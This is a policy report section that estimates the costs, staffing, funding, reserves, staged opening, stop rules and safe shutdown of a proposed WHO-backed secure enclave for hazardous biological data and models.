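Withdrawing an operator's approval would not bring back data the operator already had. The World Anti-Doping Agency suspended its accredited laboratory in Moscow in 2015 and later revoked its accreditation. The laboratory could no longer test samples for international sport, but its records stayed in Russia. When investigators obtained a copy in 2019, they found someone had deleted and altered some of the data.

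The critics are therefore right about accreditation that consists of a certificate and an occasional visit. Separate control of the keys would let WHO enforce its accreditation decisions, because an operator that lost its accreditation would be left with only encrypted files and anything it had already copied during a session. WHO should refuse to accredit any operator that can open the most hazardous data on its own.

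## What the enclave would cost, how to pay for it and when to stop

If one organisation held the keys and another ran the machines, both would have to pay staff to work at night. An enclave that serves finished models would probably cost $10 million to $18 million a year. One that only holds data might cost $6 million to $11 million, and one that trains large models might cost $20 million to $38 million. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that enclaves are expensive, especially with secure computing on the scale AI needs, but give no price, so these estimates combine published prices with assumptions about staff and equipment.

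### What existing platforms cost

Secure enclaves for health data are the closest comparison. Understanding Patient Data's *Secure Data Environment Survey* (2024) collected cost estimates from British enclaves, and the table adds two larger public programmes.

| Platform | Published cost | Average per year | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL Databank, Wales | £4.5 million, 2020–2025 | £0.9 million | Welsh government |
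| OpenSAFELY, England | £8–9 million, 2020 to mid-2024 | About £2 million | Wellcome (a foundation), NHS England, research funders |
| CPRD, the British medicines regulator's enclave | £4.5 million by mid-2024 | Not known | Researchers, through licence fees |
| UK Biobank's analysis platform | About £20 million | Not known | Wellcome |
| National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), United States | $7.9 million for five months from late 2021 | $19 million at that rate | US government |
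| NHS England's network of 12 enclaves and a clinical trials service | £290 million over four years | Just over £70 million | British government |

Understanding Patient Data warns against comparing its figures, because the platforms differ in size, technology and staffing, and each organisation chose what to count. The figure for the SAIL databank, for example, probably leaves out the databank's funding from a British research council.

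The American figure comes from a contract with Palantir, the software company that supplies the N3C enclave. FedScoop's *NIH awards Palantir further contract for COVID-19 data enclave* puts the contract's ceiling at $59.5 million over two years, and ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Gets $60M NIH Contract to Continue Centralized Data Support* (2021) gives the size of the first order. The ceiling is the most the agency could order, so the final bill may have been much lower. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIH expands enclave for COVID-19 data with $36M Palantir contract* (2020) reports that the NIH had awarded an earlier $36 million contract without competition. WHO could face similarly high prices if it bought an enclave in a hurry during an outbreak.

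By December 2025 the English network hosted 559 research projects, according to NHS England's *Data for Research and Development Programme*. The funding works out at about £500,000 per project, although it also paid for the trials service and for systems that later projects will use.

At the low end, a British platform for environmental research cost £550,000 to develop and needs the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to maintain, according to *Tackling the Challenges of 21st-Century Open Science and Beyond*. That is a reasonable price for sharing ordinary data, but 1.5 staff could not monitor a secure enclave overnight.

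### How many people it takes

Staffing one monitoring post round the clock takes 5.5 people, if each works 1,600 of the year's 8,760 hours after holidays, illness and training. At an assumed $200,000 each, including pensions and benefits, that post costs $1.1 million a year, nearly as much as SAIL's average annual funding in the table.

The number of output checkers depends on the number of projects. Suppose researchers on each of 100 projects ask to release results twice a month, and two checkers each spend an hour and a half on every request. That would take 7,200 hours a year, or 4.5 full-time staff. The other staff numbers below are judgements about what the ten tests for a host would require.

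| Full-time posts | Data only | Serves models | Trains models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, day and night | 5.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Output checking | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Receiving and classifying data | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Checking and helping users | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Systems, software and security engineering | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Management, law and training | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 26 | 40 | 55 |

The two larger enclaves have a second monitoring post, which could be at the organisation that holds the keys. The same separation for a data-only enclave would cost WHO another $1.1 million a year.

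### Buying or renting processors

The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is an older graphics processor that researchers still use widely. A server with eight of them costs $200,000 to $320,000, according to GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026), while Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* gives $400,000 or more for Nvidia's own system. Their delivery estimates differ even more, with GMI Cloud giving six to 12 months and Fluence two to three weeks. Both companies sell computing, so WHO should get its own quotations before setting an opening date.

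Rental prices vary even more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year rental rose from $1.70 per processor per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for reserved blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), and GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's price as about $12.29.

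Renting one processor for a full year costs about $20,600 at $2.35 an hour, or $52,300 at Amazon's price. Buying one as part of a server costs $25,000 to $50,000, so a busy enclave would usually recover the purchase price in saved rent within a year or two, not counting electricity and space. A pilot that used its processors only a few hours a week would spend less by renting.

The budget assumes two servers for data only, eight for serving models and 64 for training. The 64 servers hold 512 processors. If each processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, together they could repeat the training of Evo 2 in nearly four months. Retraining an existing model on a few thousand new sequences would need far less computing, and many virologists would only want to do that.

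Confidential computing doesn't have to add much to the cloud bill for small jobs. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) tested it as a way to check the calculations in academic papers and found an average cost of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper on two commercial clouds. The larger expense for an enclave would be engineers who can adapt biological software to the protected hardware.

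### The annual budget

The ranges below assume that each employee costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year and that servers last four years. They use 2026 prices and do not account for inflation or exchange rates.

| Cost per year, in millions of dollars | Data only | Serves models | Trains models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.9–6.5 | 6.0–10.0 | 8.3–13.8 | Assumed posts and pay |
| Processor servers, including replacements | 0.1–0.2 | 0.4–0.8 | 3.2–6.4 | Published prices, assumed numbers |
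| Storage, networks, electricity and secure rooms | 0.6–1.3 | 1.2–2.5 | 4.0–8.0 | Assumed |
| Outside security tests and audits | 0.4–0.8 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.0–2.0 | Assumed |
| Software, insurance and user training | 0.5–1.0 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.5–3.0 | Assumed |
| WHO's overhead | 0.7–1.3 | 1.2–2.1 | 2.3–4.3 | Assumed rate of 13% |
| Total | 6.2–11.1 | 10.4–18.4 | 20.3–37.5 | |

Staff account for more than half the cost of the two smaller enclaves. For the one that serves models, assuming high rather than low salaries adds $4 million a year, while choosing expensive rather than cheap servers adds only $400,000. WHO could therefore save more by choosing a city with lower salaries than by negotiating lower server prices, provided it could still hire good engineers there.

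The data-only enclave would cost several times as much as OpenSAFELY, which is plausible because OpenSAFELY's tools run on records that two medical software companies already hold, and its budget did not have to cover defences against people trying to steal the means to make a virus more dangerous. An operator with spare staff and secure rooms might still charge less than the figure in the table.

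The budget leaves out setup costs. A cautious planner would set aside a full year's running costs to cover the period before the first researcher logs in. For a training enclave, the servers alone would cost $13 million to $26 million up front, though the table spreads that over four years.

### What WHO could afford

A round figure for the enclave's cost is $20 million a year, which is slightly above the range for serving models and at the bottom of the range for training them. That is $40 million a biennium, or about 1 per cent of WHO's $4.2 billion base budget. It is also nearly a tenth of the $420 million gap of May 2026, or close to a fifth if Tedros's later figures mean the gap has since halved.

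WHO could afford 1 per cent if its members wanted an enclave badly enough, but they would have other uses for the money. In May 2026 the emergency contingency fund was at least $80 million below its target, and $40 million would have covered half of that. A health minister from a country with an Ebola outbreak could reasonably prefer to refill the fund.

Even so, securing multi-year funding is probably harder than raising enough money. NHS England had over £200 million for the first three years of its programme, yet vacancies often exceeded 25 per cent, according to its *Appendix D*, and the programme relied on temporary staff who cost more. NHS England's *Value for money assessment* attributes the unfilled posts to repeated one-year settlements, which made permanent hiring difficult even though the government had agreed to a three-year programme.

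The programme also underspent by about £5 million a year while those posts were empty. Approvals came late, and the budget's split between equipment and running costs did not match the programme's needs. In the model-serving enclave, a 25 per cent vacancy rate would leave ten posts unfilled, almost as many as it needs for all its 24-hour monitoring.

This is one programme in one country, and a WHO enclave would be much smaller. A few governments and foundations could still easily find $20 million a year between them, but persuading them to commit it for ten years would be much harder.

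### Ways to pay

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | Every member has a stake | Competes with all of WHO's other work | WHO's rule-making and oversight |
| Earmarked grant from one donor | Can start quickly | May end with the project | A pilot |
| Trust fund with several donors | Can survive the loss of one | Takes time to negotiate | Running costs |
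| Endowment | Can last indefinitely | Needs a very large sum at the start | A few essential posts |
| User fees | Rises with demand | Excludes poorer researchers | Extra computing for companies |
| Payment by the host state | Can include buildings and guards | Gives one government influence | The site and its security |

Paying $20 million a year from membership fees would take nearly 4 per cent of what members other than the United States owe in 2026. Fees would be better suited to funding the small team that sets the rules, because WHO would need that team no matter who ran the machines.

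A foundation is the most likely source of money for a pilot. The philanthropy Sentinel Bio is already working with CEPI on the safeguards for its vaccine platform, as Carter and Olsen describe. A company might also offer free computing. Microsoft gave Britain's Alan Turing Institute $5 million of cloud time, according to *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019). Such a gift would cover processors, which are a small part of the budget for the two smaller enclaves, but someone else would have to pay the salaries.

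In a multi-donor trust fund, several donors pay into one account under one agreement. McCool's *UK establishes Health Data Research Service to improve NHS data access* reports that Britain's new service combines up to £500 million from the government with £100 million from Wellcome. WHO has some practice in asking many donors at once. Its *Proposed programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) describes its first "investment round", a campaign for predictable and flexible funding. The agreement for an enclave should limit each donor's share and require donors to pay at least a year ahead.

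An endowment invests a sum of money and spends only the returns. If it can safely spend 4 per cent a year, $20 million of annual income requires $500 million, which is more than WHO's base-budget gap in May 2026. A smaller endowment of about $27.5 million would pay for one monitoring post indefinitely, if the returns held up, and would keep someone watching the logs while managers looked for new donors.

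Bloomfield and colleagues suggest charging user fees to cover running costs once public money has built the platform. CPRD recovers its full costs this way. NHS England's experience is less encouraging. It forecast about £10 million of revenue from its current pipeline of projects, some of it arriving in later years, compared with £81 million of public funding for 2025–2026. It has calculated what it would take to break even by 2027–2028, but its evaluators call that path challenging.

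If 100 projects shared the whole cost of a data-only enclave, each would pay $62,000 to $111,000 a year. The virologist in Nairobi would probably have to give up her project. *The challenges of replication* warns that large fees could reduce the number of research groups that use secure environments. A WHO enclave should give scientists at poorer institutions free access and charge companies for heavy computing, but it should not depend on that income to pay its security staff.

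The most workable combination is for a trust fund to cover running costs, the host state to pay for the site, and membership fees to fund WHO's own rule-making. This would be slow to arrange, but a single foundation could pay for the pilot in the meantime.

### When a large donor leaves

Suppose an enclave costs $20 million a year, and a donor that pays 40 per cent of this, or $8 million, gives a year's notice that it will withdraw. To stay fully open for 24 months after the notice, the enclave needs $8 million in reserve if the donor keeps paying during the notice year. It needs $16 million if the donor stops paying at once, as the United States did with WHO.

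Closing the enclave would cost $13 million, assuming it takes a year. For the first six months the enclave would run at 70 per cent of its normal cost, or $7 million, because researchers would be finishing their work and the guards and engineers would have to stay. For the next six months it would run at 40 per cent, or $4 million, while staff return and destroy data. Another $2 million would pay for legal work, outside checks and bonuses for staff who stay to the end.

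| What the reserve has to cover | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| 24 months open, if the donor pays through its notice year | $8 million |
| 24 months open, if the donor stops paying at once | $16 million |
| Closure over a year, with no income from anyone | $13 million |
| 24 months open without the donor, then closure with no income | $29 million |

The other donors might keep paying during a closure, but the enclave's managers should not count on it, because few finance ministries want to fund something that is about to close. The $13 million for closure has to be in the bank before the enclave receives any hazardous data. The other $16 million gives managers time to find a new donor, and they could build it up over the first few years. Limiting every donor to 20 per cent of the budget would cut the $16 million to $8 million.

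The commitment comes to about $250 million, which covers a year of set-up, ten years of operation and the full reserve. A data-only enclave in the middle of its cost range would need about $110 million on the same basis. The reserve would need its own account, so that WHO could not spend it on emergency work.

### Opening in stages

WHO and its funders can learn a good deal before risking any dangerous data. Each stage below should begin only after testers from outside both WHO and the operating organisation have confirmed that the enclave is ready.

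| Stage | What the enclave holds | Outside test that opens the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) and decoys | Testers fail to break into the empty system |
| 2 | Low-hazard data, at BDL-0 and BDL-1 | Users with ordinary accounts cannot remove the decoys, and night staff catch an administrator's simulated theft |
| 3 | BDL-3 data, then finished models trained on them | An assessor confirms security level SL3, output checkers catch hidden dangerous results, and staff complete a practice shutdown |
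| 4 | BDL-4 data and models trained on them, and new training runs | An assessor confirms SL4, and testers cannot get model weights out |

The first stage should last at least six months. If a data-only enclave failed during that stage, its funders would lose roughly $9 million to $17 million, including the set-up cost, but no dangerous dataset would be lost. The funders could reduce that loss by renting space on an existing system.

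The second stage should last at least a year, because some problems appear only with real users. Checkers get tired, experienced engineers resign, and researchers complain about waiting. Staff should publish how long applicants from each region wait for a decision. They should also rehearse an emergency release of data.

BDL-1 data do not need an enclave, so scientists may see little reason to use one instead of their own computers. Free use of processors and good technical help might attract enough of them for a fair trial. If nobody uses it even with these incentives, the funders will have evidence of weak demand before they spend more.

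Funders should not expect many scientific results from the early stages. NHS England found that its programme would spend most of the first three years or so developing its systems, data and procedures. The programme's business case forecast £1.6 billion of benefits over ten years, but the evaluators could not measure progress towards that figure. It would be more sensible to judge an enclave by how many projects it completes and whether each one needed data that its researchers could not have safely obtained any other way.

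### When to stop

Managers will often have a good reason to wait another month before closing a service, so the funding agreement should specify in advance which warning signs would require closure. The limits below are proposals that outside security specialists should adjust before the enclave opens.

| Warning sign | Stop taking new data when | Suspend research when |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled security posts | More than 10% are empty for three months | Any shift has nobody on duty |
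| Late security updates | One urgent update is more than 72 hours late | An attacker could use the flaw to reach hazardous data |
| Overdue audit findings | Any high-risk finding is 30 days overdue | It is 90 days overdue |
| Low reserves | The forecast for the next year falls below the cost of closure | The balance itself falls below the cost of closure |

A suspension can be short. If a guard's illness causes it, research can resume when a replacement arrives. But if money runs short, WHO has to start closing the enclave unless donors refill the reserve within 30 days, because every further month of operation spends money needed for the shutdown. The outside assessor should be able to order a suspension without the Director-General's consent, and WHO should publicly disclose every suspension.

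Limits so strict that the enclave shuts down whenever a patch is late will frustrate researchers and might make it unavailable in an outbreak. A suspension should therefore stop access to hazardous material but leave low-hazard work running on separate machines, if the problem does not affect them.

### How to shut down safely

Closing need not mean losing the work. NHS England's programme is ending, but a new government-owned company, the Health Data Research Service, is taking shape as its successor, according to NHS England's *Data for Research and Development Programme*. A WHO enclave should look for a successor too, and move to a full shutdown if none passes the same security tests. The steps are:

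1. Managers stop accepting data, users and new projects, and tell everyone the closing date. Monitoring stays at full strength, since departing staff and distracted managers make this a good time for a theft.
2. Researchers get a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to finish their analyses. Output checkers review the last results as carefully as the first, even if there is a queue.
3. Staff end all running jobs, close users' accounts and cancel their digital certificates.
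4. The operator lists every copy of every dataset and model, including backups and models that researchers retrained. Each owner chooses whether to take the material back, move it to another approved enclave or have it destroyed. The original agreements have to say who owns a retrained model, because its data and its starting weights may have come from different places.
5. Staff send encrypted copies to the new hosts, which confirm that the files are complete before anyone deletes the originals.
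6. Whoever holds the encryption keys destroys them, which leaves the remaining files unreadable. If the owner alone holds the keys, as in the Swiss arrangement in *Beyond Pre-Training*, it can do this without trusting the operator. Destroying keys does nothing about copies that someone decrypted earlier, so staff also wipe or shred the drives.
7. An outside assessor checks the list against the destroyed equipment and gives each owner a written confirmation.
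8. WHO seals the access logs and keeps them for at least ten years, with money set aside for someone to answer questions about them. A stolen dataset may not come to light until long after the enclave has closed, and investigators will need to know who had used it.
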